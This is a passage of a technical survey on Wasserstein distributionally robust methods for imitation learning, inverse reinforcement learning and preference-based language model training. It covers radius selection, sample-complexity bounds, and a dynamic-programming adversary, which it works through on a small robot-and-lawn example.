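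The cart is unstable when nobody steers, but *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The instability then comes from feedback between the system and an imperfect copy of the expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites Simchowitz and colleagues for the conclusion that changing the learning procedure cannot prevent this in general. A Wasserstein ball changes only the learning procedure, so it must be combined with better data or assumptions about the demonstrator. When states and actions are discrete, compounding is milder, and changing the loss alone can remove the harmful dependence on the horizon.

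### Taylor series imitation learning

*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the demonstrator recovers from small mistakes. Suppose each of the demonstrator's actions is perturbed by at most Δ. The system is incrementally input-to-state stable if the effect of a different starting point fades and the perturbed path always stays within g(Δ) of the original, where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. For the cart, g(Δ) = Δ because the demonstrator corrects each displacement at the next step.

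This assumption resolves the circular dependence between the policy and the radius. If the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's by at most g⁻¹(ε) at every state within ε of the demonstration, the learner stays within ε of the demonstration. The proof treats the learner as a demonstrator with perturbed actions. While the learner is within ε, the perturbations are small enough to keep its next state within ε too, so the same argument applies at every step.

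For the cart, the learner and demonstrator differ by at most |2 − k|ε + 0.01 at states within ε of the line, and this difference must not exceed ε. With k = 1.5, the smallest ε that works is 0.02, which is also the largest offset the learner would approach. No ε works with k = 1, because the bound is then ε + 0.01.

The condition covers states that the demonstrator never visited, so the learner cannot check it by comparing actions on the recorded states alone. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore also match the derivatives of the two policies. In the example, the first derivatives differ by |2 − k|, which the learner cannot infer from the recorded actions on the line. If g(Δ) is proportional to Δ, first derivatives are enough. Demonstrators that recover less well require higher derivatives and more data. If g(Δ) shrinks only like Δ^(1/r), with r ≥ 1, achieving a gap of at most ε with probability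 1 − δ takes on the order of ε^(−r)/δ demonstrations.

This guarantee shows how the error shrinks, but it is of little use for computing a radius from a few demonstrations. It assumes that some policy in the learner's class fits the data almost perfectly, and it contains a constant that the theorem specifies only as less than one million.

Matching derivatives also requires access to the expert's derivatives. The experts in the experiments were neural networks, so the learner could compute these exactly. A variant that estimates them from the expert's actions at nearby states performed comparably, but a fixed set of recordings may not contain such states. On simulated robots, behavioural cloning that matched first derivatives nearly equalled or exceeded DAgger and DART, two standard methods that collect extra data. DAgger asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and DART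 perturbs the expert during recording.

### A controller that limits the effect of disturbances

Wind or an inaccurate model of the system can cause errors even when a learner copies the demonstrator well. Gahlawat and colleagues handle these errors separately from errors in imitation. A policy trained by matching first derivatives gives the main command, and an adaptive controller corrects it. The controller predicts the state from the known model, estimates the disturbance from the difference between the predicted and measured states, smooths this estimate, and subtracts it from the command.

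Their total imitation gap is the largest value over time of the average distance between the real system's state and the state the demonstrator would have reached without disturbances. By the triangle inequality,

total gap ≤ ρ_policy + ρ_control.

The first term bounds the learner's departure from the demonstrator in the undisturbed model. The second bounds how far disturbances and model errors then push the real system from the learner's undisturbed path. The theorems rest on three main assumptions:

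- The unknown force grows at most in proportion to the size of the state, and the noise more slowly, with known constants.
- In the undisturbed model, any two paths under the demonstrator's policy approach each other at a known exponential rate.
- Both policies are Lipschitz and their slopes change gradually, again with known constants.

With N demonstrations, ρ_policy shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N. The controller needs no training, so ρ_control does not depend on N, and more demonstrations can't bring the guaranteed gap below ρ_control. In return, the designer knows ρ_control in advance, and the real system may start from a different distribution than the demonstrator did.

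The certificate has weaknesses where the two layers meet. The theorem for the controller requires the learner's undisturbed states to have bounded moments, which training does not ensure. Gahlawat and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the final guarantee relative to the recorded starting points instead of the distribution they came from. The controller also needs paths to converge under the learned policy, but they assume convergence only under the demonstrator's policy. They propose treating the difference between the two policies as another disturbance.

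The bound on ρ_policy is also incomplete. The theorem of Pfrommer and colleagues guarantees a small error for a new starting point with probability 1 − δ. The total gap uses an average over starting points, so it also depends on the size of the error in the remaining cases, which the proof does not bound.

The experiment used a four-dimensional system with 20 demonstrations and 100 test runs. The learned policy behaved as predicted without disturbances but became unstable with them. Adding the controller stabilised it and kept the gap bounded. The experiment doesn't compare this gap with a computed value of the certificate, so it doesn't show how tight the guarantee is.

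### Training against the controller's radius

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) use the controller's bound during training. Their balls around the expert's states have radius ρ + ρ_a, where ρ is the controller's bound on the effect of unknown disturbances and ρ_a covers known random noise. If L is now the Lipschitz constant of one step of the system under the learned policy, the mean squared deviation caused by this noise satisfies

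next deviation ≤ L² × current deviation + the noise added in one step.

They prove that the deviation is finite over any finite horizon, but its size depends heavily on L. In their drone simulation, the noise adds 0.0006 to the mean squared deviation at each 0.01-second step. After 100 steps, the recursion gives a root-mean-square deviation of at most 0.06 for L = 0.9, 0.24 for L = 1 and about 740 for L = 1.1. These values of L are illustrations, not measurements from the paper. The proposition as printed uses the mean squared deviation as the radius, but the proof shows that the radius is its square root.

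Training requires the expert's actions at the states the adversary chooses. The method estimates these by extrapolating from the recorded action and the derivatives of the expert's policy at the recorded state, which becomes less reliable as the Wasserstein radius grows.

A second term in the loss discourages unsafe states by penalizing the policy when its predicted next position does not keep a margin of (ρ + ρ_a)/√(p/m) from each safety limit. Here p is the accepted probability of a violation, m is the number of limits, and each limit is written with a vector of length 1. With two limits and p = 0.05, the margin is 6.3 times the radius ρ + ρ_a. Because the loss only penalizes violations of this margin, training does not guarantee safety.

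In the simulation, a drone learned from 10 demonstrations, each with 150 data points, to fly a circle of radius 0.8. The safe region ended at 0.8 in two directions, so the circle touched its edges. With standard derivative matching, the drone followed the circle when there were no disturbances but drifted when there were, and adding the controller brought it closer again. It entered the unsafe region in all three cases. With the robust and safety-aware policy, the drone followed most of the circle and turned inwards near the edges. Since this policy added robustness and safety-awareness together, the comparison doesn't show how much the Wasserstein ball contributed.

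Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose the radius empirically. They explain that the controller's bound depends on the learned policy, while training the policy requires the bound. They leave the joint design of the two to future work, so the simulation has no certificate.

### Preferences between responses

Wasserstein balls are also used to train language models from human preferences. The prompt is treated as the state and the whole response as the action. In this formulation, the next prompt doesn't depend on the response, so errors don't compound from one data point to the next.

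Each data point contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, both measured against a reference model. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) place a Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution of all four items. For training, they approximate the worst case by penalizing how steeply the loss changes with the data. This approximation holds when the ball's radius shrinks like 1/√n for n comparisons.

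They prove that the error in the robust model's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for the ordinary method. They leave open whether a better proof would remove the difference. On a test of following instructions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.62 with the Wasserstein ball and 0.55 without it. A Kullback–Leibler ball did better than both, at 0.74.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) keeps the two responses fixed and uses separate balls for the prompts, the labels and the mix of user groups. The ball for labels lets the adversary reverse each preference with probability up to ρ. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, so that the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Reversing the label raises the loss by m, so the worst case adds ρm whenever m is positive. The ordinary loss keeps falling as m grows, but the robust loss is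 smallest at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), about 2.9 for ρ = 0.05. The method perturbs the prompts' numerical representations by gradient ascent, as in adversarial training.

Jian and Yang tested several methods on data whose prompts, preferences and groups all differed from those in training. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 82.6% for the ordinary method, 84.2% for the single ball of Xu and colleagues, and 85.3% for the separate balls. With a different model of 1 billion parameters, accuracy was lower with the single ball (86.7%) than without a ball (87.4%).

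## How large the ball should be, and what it then guarantees

A learner may want any of three things from the radius ε:

- Coverage: the ball contains the true distribution P with probability at least 1 − β.
- A certificate: with probability at least 1 − β, the optimal worst-case loss is no lower than the learned reward's expected loss on new demonstrations.
- Convergence: as N grows, the optimal worst-case loss approaches the lowest expected loss of any candidate reward.

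Here P is the distribution of the demonstrator's trajectories, and the probability is over the random draw of the N demonstrations. Coverage implies a certificate, but a certificate can hold at a much smaller radius than coverage requires.

### From coverage to a certificate

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive the certificate in four steps:

1. Choose ε so that W(P, P̂) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − β.
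2. Whenever this inequality holds, P is one of the distributions open to the adversary. For every w, the expected loss under P is then at most the worst-case loss.
3. Because this is true for all w at once, it is true for the ŵ that the learner picks after seeing the data.
4. The worst-case loss of ŵ is the minimum Ĵ that the learner has computed. So the expected loss of ŵ is at most Ĵ, with probability at least 1 − β.

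The third step removes the optimizer's curse, because the bound also covers weights that depend on the data.

For the four-step robot, the ordinary maximum entropy fit has an average loss of 3.01. With the sum distance and ε = 0.25, the robust fit has weights (1.69, −1.69) and Ĵ = 3.47. Its expected loss is therefore at most 3.47 if P is within 0.25 of the recordings. Completely random behaviour would have a loss of 5.55.

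The certificate can also hold when the ball does not contain P. Suppose the true mean total is (3.75, 0.25), while the recorded mean is (3.5, 0.5). P is then at least 0.5 from the data and outside the ball, but the expected loss of the robust weights is only 2.20, because the demonstrator behaves better on average than in the recordings.

In inverse optimization, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues multiply the certificate for the suboptimality loss by 2/κ to get a certificate for the predictability loss. This requires the cost to have positive curvature κ, so it doesn't work for linear rewards.

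### How many demonstrations coverage takes

Let each data point consist of d numbers. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a theorem from statistics that gives coverage, for d above 2, at the radius

ε_N(β) = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/d),

provided that N is large enough for this to be at most 1. For smaller N, the exponent 1/d changes to 1/a, where a comes from the tail condition below. The exponent is 1/2 for d = 1, and d = 2 has a slightly more complicated formula. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues apply the result to inverse optimization, where d counts the numbers in the signal and the response together.

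The theorem assumes that the data points are independent draws from the same distribution and that large values are rare enough for E[exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ)] to be finite for some a > 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on a, this expectation and d. Feature totals satisfy the second assumption if the features are bounded and the horizon is finite.

A trajectory of 20 steps with three numbers per step has d = 60, so halving the radius takes 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times as many demonstrations. If each data point is instead a vector of five feature totals, halving the radius takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional demonstrations, since β appears only inside a logarithm.

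The slow rate is not a weakness of the proof. Kuhn and colleagues point out that even the best-placed N points cannot in general approach the true distribution faster than N^(−1/d). A volume argument shows why. Suppose all d numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the distance is the largest difference. The trajectories within r of any of N points then fill at most N(2r)ᵈ of the space. For d = 60 this is tiny until r is close to one half. It follows that a ball around N demonstrations needs at least these radii to contain P:

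| Demonstrations | d = 60 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

In 60 dimensions, a million demonstrations are hardly better than one well-placed demonstration.

Radii that come with a guarantee are far larger. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives a formula for the radius that has no unknown constants and applies to data in a bounded region. With the largest-difference distance and 95% confidence, the radius falls below the width of the region only after about 1.8 million demonstrations for d = 5, and more than 10⁵⁶⁷ for d = 60. Until then, the ball contains every distribution on the region, so the learner guards against the single worst trajectory.

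A longer horizon therefore requires a larger radius for whole-trajectory balls, because it adds dimensions and, under the sum metric, increases the distances between trajectories. With feature totals, d stays the same but the totals can still grow. If doubling the horizon doubles every total, the radius also doubles, and bringing it back to its old value takes 32 times as many demonstrations with five features. If the learner only needs the same accuracy relative to the total return, it needs no extra demonstrations.

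### Trajectories with few degrees of freedom

Real trajectories rarely fill all 60 dimensions. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, not on the number of coordinates used to describe a data point. Roughly, the intrinsic dimension is s if the number of small balls of diameter r needed to cover almost all the probability grows like r^(−s). For s above 2, the average Wasserstein distance shrinks at nearly the rate N^(−1/s).

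Suppose a trajectory has 20 steps, each with two state numbers and one action number, and the environment is smooth and deterministic. The initial state and the 20 actions then determine the whole trajectory, so its intrinsic dimension is at most 22. If the demonstrator's policy is also smooth and deterministic, the initial state alone determines the trajectory, and the dimension is at most 2. Independent noise at every step raises the dimension again.

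Weed and Bach show that when noise moves trajectories at most η away from a surface of dimension s, the error still falls at the fast rate until N reaches about (3η)^(−s). This assumes distances are scaled so that the largest between any two trajectories is 1. For s = 4 and η = 0.01, the fast rate lasts until about 1.2 million demonstrations. Even then, the bound on the average distance, 67.5·N^(−1/4), is about 2, which is uninformative because no distance can exceed 1. The result explains why the error may fall quickly, but it does not give a usable radius in this example.

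The bound for clustered data is more useful. Suppose a taxi driver has five regular routes and every recorded trip lies within 0.01 of one of them, on the same scale. For N trips, up to 12,500, the average distance between the data and the true distribution is then at most 12√(5/N), whatever the dimension. At 12,500 trips, this is 0.24. The distance also varies little between datasets. It exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²), so at 12,500 trips, adding 0.011 to the radius is enough for 95% confidence.

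To use these bounds, the learner must know in advance either the number and spread of the routes or the dimension of the surface. It cannot determine either from a handful of demonstrations.

### A smaller radius that protects only the loss

Coverage bounds the error in the mean of every Lipschitz function of the trajectory at once. A learner with a linear reward needs a much weaker guarantee, because its loss depends on P only through the mean feature total.

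On an unrestricted support, the ball allows exactly the mean totals within ε of the recorded one. So if the true mean total is within ε, the certificate holds for every w, even if P itself is outside the ball. Suppose there are k features between 0 and 1 per step and the distance is the largest difference in totals. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the following radius is enough with probability at least 1 − β:

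ε = T·√(ln(2k/β) / (2N)).

Halving the ball's radius takes four times as many demonstrations, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. This follows directly from a textbook inequality and is not a published result on demonstrations.

For the robot, with T = 4, k = 2 and β = 0.05, a radius of 0.25 requires 561 demonstrations. With only four, the radius is 2.96, which is too large for this kind of certificate to be useful. The mean total of random behaviour, (2, 2), is then well inside the ball, so the robust learner returns w = 0.

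Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, choose the radius in a related way. Let w* be the weights with the lowest expected loss under P. They require the ball to contain some distribution under which w* is optimal, but it need not contain P. The smallest such radius is the distance from the data to the nearest distribution that satisfies the optimality condition for w*. They work out how this distance varies between datasets and set ε to its (1 − β) quantile.

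In the maximum entropy model with deterministic outcomes, w* is optimal exactly when the mean feature total equals the one the model predicts. On an unrestricted support, the smallest radius is therefore the distance between the recorded and true mean totals. If the robot makes independent choices with probabilities 7/8 and 1/8, the 95% quantile of this distance is about 1.48/√N, so a radius of 0.25 requires about 35 demonstrations instead of 561. The number is smaller because the calculation uses the actual spread of the totals and an approximation that becomes exact only as N grows.

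With the number of dimensions fixed, Blanchet and colleagues' radius typically shrinks at the rate 1/√N. In experiments with the square-root lasso, a form of penalised linear regression, choosing the radius this way worked about as well as cross-validation and didn't require refitting the model for many radii. The theory behind it gives no guarantee for a given small N.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, closes this gap for general losses. With a radius of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, the expected loss of every candidate is at most its worst-case loss plus a remainder of order 1/N, with high probability. For the 1-Wasserstein distance, the conditions are:

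- Large values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution, so that E[exp(b‖ξ‖²)] is finite for some b > 0. Any bounded distribution qualifies.
- The losses are Lipschitz in the data. They also reach their greatest steepness far from the data, on an unbounded support, so that the worst case equals the average loss plus ε times the Lipschitz constant.
- The set of candidates is not too large, and the loss changes smoothly from one candidate to the next.

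The negative return and the maximum entropy loss meet the second condition when feature totals are unrestricted. If the condition fails because the support is bounded, the guarantee still applies to the average loss plus the full Lipschitz penalty, but it may not apply to the worst case over the ball.

The radius now depends on the number of weights, as it did before on the number of data dimensions. With five weights between −1 and 1 and data points at most 1 apart, the formula gives a radius of 0.30 for 1,000 demonstrations and 0.013 for a million, at about 95% confidence. In the uniform example above, coverage in 60 dimensions needed radii of at least 0.44 and 0.39 for the same numbers of demonstrations. For four demonstrations, the formula gives a radius of 2.9, nearly three times the width of the data. The stated failure probability also includes a term 1/N, so this version cannot reach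 95% confidence with 20 demonstrations or fewer. Gao has a second bound that sometimes removes the dependence on the number of weights.

The smaller radius gives a guarantee only for the class of losses the learner chose it for, so someone who later uses the same ball to bound the probability of a crash has no guarantee that the bound holds.

The best radius for estimation can be smaller still. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) describes an estimator of the inverse covariance matrix whose expected error is lowest when the radius shrinks like 1/N. The radius that gives the most accurate estimate may not give a valid certificate.

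### Using independence between parts of the data

When a data point consists of independent parts, Chaouach and colleagues put one Wasserstein ball around the recorded distribution of each part and combine the balls into a structured ambiguity set. The set's size shrinks like N^(−1/d_max), where d_max is the dimension of the largest part. The confidence level for the whole set is the product of the levels for the parts, (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)⋯.

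Suppose the 60 numbers describe four robots that move independently, with 15 numbers each. Halving the size of the set then takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as many recordings, instead of 2⁶⁰ times as many. One robot's trajectory can't be split into 20 steps in the same way, because each state depends on the one before.

The centre of the set combines every recorded path of one robot with every recorded path of the others. With 100 recorded paths for each of four robots, it has 100⁴ = 100 million points. If the loss is a sum of one term per robot, finding the worst case splits into four separate problems, and the learner does not have to list these points. For other losses, Chaouach and colleagues offer a larger, convex set, but the number of points can then become a problem.

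### Computing the radius from the recordings

Formulas for the radius must hold for every distribution that satisfies their assumptions. Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, instead compute a bound specific to the observed data. Their method divides a bounded region into M cells, moves every sample to a representative point in its cell, and computes a confidence interval for the true probability of each cell. It then solves an optimization problem to find the cell probabilities within these intervals that give the largest bound on the distance to the true distribution. The size of this problem depends on M and not on the number of samples, N.

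On a 50-dimensional dataset, 100 representative points gave a bound of 0.5 on the 2-Wasserstein distance. The standard approach used over 100,000 points and gave a bound above 11 at the same confidence.

The learner can compute the radius only after seeing the data, and the samples must still be independent. The region must be bounded and known in advance, because the bound has to allow for probability where no sample has fallen. For example, if there are two cells and all four demonstrations fall into one, the 95% bound still allows the other a probability of 67%. The theorem also assumes the cells are fixed beforehand, so a learner that uses demonstrations to choose the cells should use separate ones for the counts in each cell.

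### Cross-validation and held-out demonstrations

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend against using their own coverage formula to set the radius in practice. Its constants are larger than necessary, it does not use the observed data, and a certificate often holds even when the ball does not contain the true distribution. They suggest cross-validation, as in the inverse optimization experiments, or bootstrapping, which resamples the data.

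Choosing the radius by cross-validation usually gives good predictions, but the worst-case loss at that radius is no longer an upper bound on the true expected loss that holds with a known probability. With four demonstrations, the choice is also unreliable because each held-out set may contain only one trajectory.

One way to certify the expected loss is to set aside n demonstrations and use them only after choosing the radius and the weights. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − β, the expected loss is at most the average loss on these demonstrations plus B·√(ln(1/β)/(2n)). With n = 100 and 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.12B in any dimension. This bound is often tighter than any that a ball provides. However, setting demonstrations aside leaves fewer for training, and the bound covers only new demonstrations from the same distribution,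 whereas a ball can also cover a limited change in that distribution.

### The steps of one trajectory are not separate samples

All these guarantees assume independent data points. Four demonstrations of 20 steps contain 80 state-action pairs, but these are not independent, because a demonstrator who drifts left at one step will probably still be on the left at the next. The steps also have different distributions, because the first states differ systematically from the last.

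Suppose a feature has the same variance at every step and correlation ρ between any two steps of a trajectory. The average over N trajectories of T steps is then as accurate as an average over

NT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent values. For N = 4, T = 20 and ρ = 0.5, this is 7.6 rather than 80. A learner that counts 80 samples would underestimate the error of the average by a factor of 3.2. If the demonstrator makes one choice at the start and sticks to it, ρ is 1 and there are only four independent values.

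The safe choice is to treat each trajectory as one data point and set N to the number of trajectories. Cross-validation should likewise leave out whole trajectories, because a single held-out step is easy to predict from its neighbours. Steps that are far apart in a long recording may be nearly independent. A bound could use this, but it would need an assumption about how quickly the dependence between steps decays, and none of the theorems above includes one.

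Separate trajectories can be dependent too. Ten people who each record ten walks provide 100 trajectories, but only ten independent examples of how people differ. If the learner has to predict how a new person walks, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 100.

### An allowance for measurement noise

With noisy sensors, the recordings come from a distribution P_in, while the learner cares about the clean distribution P_out. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues assume that the distance between the two is at most a known number ε₀. By the triangle inequality,

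W(P_out, P̂) ≤ W(P_out, P_in) + W(P_in, P̂) ≤ ε₀ + ε_N(β)

with probability at least 1 − β. A ball of radius ε₀ + ε_N(β) therefore covers the clean distribution.

Errors that never exceed ε₀ satisfy the assumption, but for the 1-Wasserstein distance it is enough that their average size is at most ε₀, because pairing each clean trajectory with its noisy recording gives a transport plan whose average distance equals the average error. Gaussian noise that meets this condition is therefore allowed, even though individual errors can be arbitrarily large. How much noise a given ε₀ allows depends on the ground metric, as with the sensor that shifted every position by 0.1.

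More demonstrations reduce ε_N(β) but not ε₀. Even with unlimited data, the worst-case loss of a given reward can exceed its expected loss on clean trajectories by up to 2ε₀ times the Lipschitz constant. Up to half of this gap can come from the error in the ball's centre, and up to half from the adversary's choice of distribution within the ball.

The learner cannot determine ε₀ from the recordings alone, because a steady demonstrator with a poor sensor can produce the same data as an unsteady one with a perfect sensor. It has to get ε₀ from the sensor's specification or a separate test. If the errors in the feature totals average to zero, a learner whose loss is linear in those totals needs no allowance for the errors, because the noisy and clean totals have the same mean.

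### What the learner converges to

Without measurement noise, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove convergence when the radius and β shrink suitably as N grows, for instance with β = exp(−√N). If the loss grows at most linearly with the data and has no upward jumps, the certificate converges to the lowest achievable expected loss. If the loss also has no downward jumps in the weights and the candidate set is closed, any limit point of the learned weights is optimal.

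Their example of a loss with a jump applies to the robot. Suppose the robot never touches the lawn, and the loss is 1 for any contact with grass, however small. At any positive radius, the adversary can move every walk slightly onto the grass, so the worst-case loss is 1 although the true loss is 0.

The optimal weights may differ from the demonstrator's. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues define an identifiability loss, the squared difference between the true and candidate costs, but an observer who doesn't know the true cost can't compute it. Because many costs lead to the same choices, the observer can at best learn which responses are optimal in each situation.

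Suppose the robot always achieves (4, 0), the best available total. The weights (½, −1) and (1, −0.1) both explain this perfectly, and with the sum distance and an unrestricted support, both have a worst-case suboptimality loss of exactly ε. In a new garden, the robot must either cross one patch of grass, for a total of (4, 1), or take a detour, for a total of (3, 0). The detour scores higher under the first weights, and crossing the grass scores higher under the second. We can't determine which weights are right from the certificate or from any number of further recordings from the old garden.

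## How computation grows with the length of the trajectories

The number of possible trajectories usually grows exponentially with the horizon T. Suppose the robot walks beside a lawn in one of three lanes: the path, the kerb or the grass. Its first step is on the path, and from one step to the next it can stay in its lane or move to a neighbouring one. There are 12 such walks of four steps, about 16 million of 20 steps and more than 10³⁷ of 100 steps.

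Some of the earlier methods never list trajectories. On an unrestricted support, the norm penalty needs only the mean feature total, which takes about NT additions per feature. Maximum entropy learning also needs Z(w), a sum over all trajectories. If actions have certain outcomes, let Z_t(s) be the part of this sum that comes from step t onwards, starting in state s. Then

Z_t(s) = Σ_a exp(w·φ(s, a)) · Z_{t+1}(s′),

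where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Working backwards from Z_{T+1} = 1 takes T passes over the possible transitions.

Restricting the support to feasible trajectories makes the adversary's search harder, because the norm penalty then gives only an upper bound on the damage the adversary can do.

### A dynamic program for the adversary

At a price λ, the adversary's search near demonstration i minimises the return plus λ times the distance. If the reward and the ground metric both add up over time, this total is a sum of one charge per step:

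r(s_t, a_t) + λ·δ(step t of the new trajectory, step t of demonstration i).

Future charges depend on the robot's current state but not on how the robot reached it. The adversary can therefore work backwards from the last step, storing C[t][s], the lowest total charge from step t onwards, for each step t and state s.

```
low = 0;  high = Lipschitz constant of the return
repeat until high − low is small:
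    λ = (low + high) / 2
    for each demonstration i:
        C[T+1][s] = 0 for every state s
        for t = T down to 1, for every state s:
            C[t][s] = minimum over feasible (a, s′) of
                r(s, a) + λ·δ((s, a), step t of i) + C[t+1][s′]
        V[i] = C[1][starting state of i]
        D[i] = distance from i to the minimising trajectory
    if mean of D > ε:  low = λ
    else:              high = λ
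lowest mean return = mean of V − λ·ε
```

The outer loop searches for the right λ, the penalty per unit of distance. If the minimising trajectories are more than ε away on average, λ is too small and must rise. When outcomes are random, the minimum is also taken over the next state s′, so the adversary chooses whether the robot slips.

With N demonstrations of T steps each and F feasible transitions (s, a, s′), each value of λ tried takes about N·T·F operations. Each further round of the outer loop halves the error in λ. In the three-lane example F is 7, so trying 30 values of λ on 50 demonstrations of 100 steps takes about a million operations. Luo and Mehrotra note that the searches for different data points are independent, so N machines can share the work.

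This program and the computation it requires follow from duality and the definitions, and are not published results on learning from demonstrations. The same is true of the variants below unless the text names a source.

### Two walks of four steps

Suppose each step has two features, progress and grass. A step on the path (P) has features (1, 0), a step on the kerb (K) has (0, 0) and a step on the lawn (L) has (0, 1). With weights w = (1, −2), their rewards are 1, 0 and −2. The distance between two steps is how many lanes apart they are, which equals the sum of the absolute differences in their features. The two demonstrations are PPPP, with a return of 4, and PPKP, with a return of 3. We set ε = 0.5.

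The Lipschitz constant is 2, so the first price is λ = 1. For PPKP, the program fills in this table from the top row down:

| Step | Recorded lane | C on the path | C on the kerb | C on the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Path | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Kerb | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Path | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | Path | 1 | – | – |

At step 3, for example, a robot on the kerb adds 0 to the total, because it matches the recording and earns no reward. Its best next move is to the lawn, which adds 0 at step 4. Following the best choices from step 1 gives PKLL, with a return of −3 at a distance of 4. The other demonstration also leads to PKLL, at a distance of 5.

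The average distance of 4.5 is far above ε, so the next penalty is 1.5 per unit of distance. PPPP now stays unchanged. For PPKP, three walks tie with a return plus penalty of 3: PPKP itself, PPKL at a distance of 2 and PKLL at a distance of 4. The adversary can divide the probability among them so that the average distance is exactly ε = 0.5, so this penalty is optimal. The lowest mean return is (4 + 3)/2 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, compared with 3.5 in the recordings.

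The norm penalty would give 2.5. The adversary would reach that value by changing PPKP to PPLP, in which the robot jumps from the path to the lawn and back without touching the kerb.

Stopping the outer loop early is safe because, by duality, the value computed in the program's last line never exceeds the true worst-case return, whatever the value of λ. At λ = 1 it is 1.0, which is a valid but loose lower bound. The exchange method, if stopped early, can overestimate the worst-case return.

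### Learning the weights

In maximum entropy learning, when outcomes are deterministic, log Z(w) is the same for every trajectory, so the adversary's program doesn't change. The robust objective is jointly convex in w and λ, because each supremum is over functions linear in both. The learner can therefore adjust them at the same time. The slope for w is the model's expected feature total minus the mean feature total of the minimising trajectories, and the slope for λ is ε minus those trajectories' mean distance.

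These slopes can grow in proportion to T. The standard guarantee for subgradient descent, the simplest suitable method, limits the number of rounds needed to a multiple of the square of the slopes. Reaching a fixed accuracy in the total return may therefore take on the order of T² rounds, each requiring computation on the order of N·T·F. For a fixed accuracy per step, the number of rounds need not grow with T.

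### Metrics and losses that need more memory

The program relies on the state containing everything that affects later charges. Some metrics require an extra variable.

The maximum metric counts only the largest deviation, so the adversary must keep track of the largest one so far. An equivalent but simpler method is to fix a limit m, delete every step that deviates from the recording by more than m, and find the lowest return among the remaining trajectories. Repeating this for M possible limits takes M times as long as one search, but the results can be reused for every λ. The example has three possible limits, 0, 1 and 2. At ε = 0.5 the adversary changes all of PPKP to PKLK, which is never more than one lane away from it, and the mean return falls to 1.5. If distances are continuous and finely measured, M can grow with T unless the learner rounds the distances.

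Time warping needs an alignment index j, the recorded step currently paired with the new trajectory. The adversary's problem and the warping distance are both minimizations, so one program can choose the trajectory and the alignment together. It considers every combination of t and j, which raises the computation to about N·T²·F. Restricting pairs to steps at most b apart lowers it to about N·T·b·F. The same program can include a penalty for repeated elements.

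The Euclidean metric has a square root, so the distance between two trajectories is not a sum over their steps. Limiting the root-mean-square distance instead solves this, because the squared distance is such a sum. The same change works for the usual form of dynamic time warping.

If the metric compares feature totals, the adversary's state must include the totals so far. With k features that are each 0 or 1 at every step, there are at most (T + 1)ᵏ combinations of totals. Computation then grows like Tᵏ⁺¹, which is manageable for two features but not for twenty.

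Computation also depends on the loss. A loss that levels off for very bad returns requires the adversary to track the return so far. Conditional value-at-risk doesn't require this, because the learner can apply its threshold after the search. Continuous states cause a different problem, because a grid with 20 cells in each of six dimensions has 64 million cells regardless of the horizon.

### When a policy must produce the distribution

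If outcomes are random and the recordings are accurate, it may be better to allow only distributions that some policy can produce. The separate searches are then not enough, because the policy does not control whether the robot slips.

With a single demonstration, the problem is still easy. All the probability has to move to one point, so the Wasserstein distance is the expected distance from the demonstration. The dynamic program works if it averages over next states instead of minimising over them.

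With several demonstrations, the transport plan has to divide the policy's trajectories among them, and the best division can depend on chance events. For example, the earlier robot slips one time in ten, but two of its four recordings contain a slip. The nearest distribution that a policy can produce is 0.4 away from the recordings, because the plan pairs recorded slips with slips wherever it can. If the adversary had to replace each demonstration with its own policy, chosen before the walk began, each policy would slip one time in ten, and the average distance would be at least 0.5.

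That restriction makes the adversary too weak, while ignoring the policy requirement makes it too strong. The two dynamic programs therefore bound the true worst case from both sides whenever the restricted ball isn't empty.

There may be no efficient exact method in general. In *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard*, Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2022) prove that computing the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of K independent fair coin flips and a distribution with two points is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A policy that flips a fair coin at each of K steps produces the first distribution, and two demonstrations could form the second.

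The proof varies the weights of the two points. The distance is smallest when each point's weight equals the share of coin sequences closest to it, because every sequence can then move to its nearest point. Finding that share amounts to counting the sets of items that fit into a knapsack, which is known to be #P-hard.

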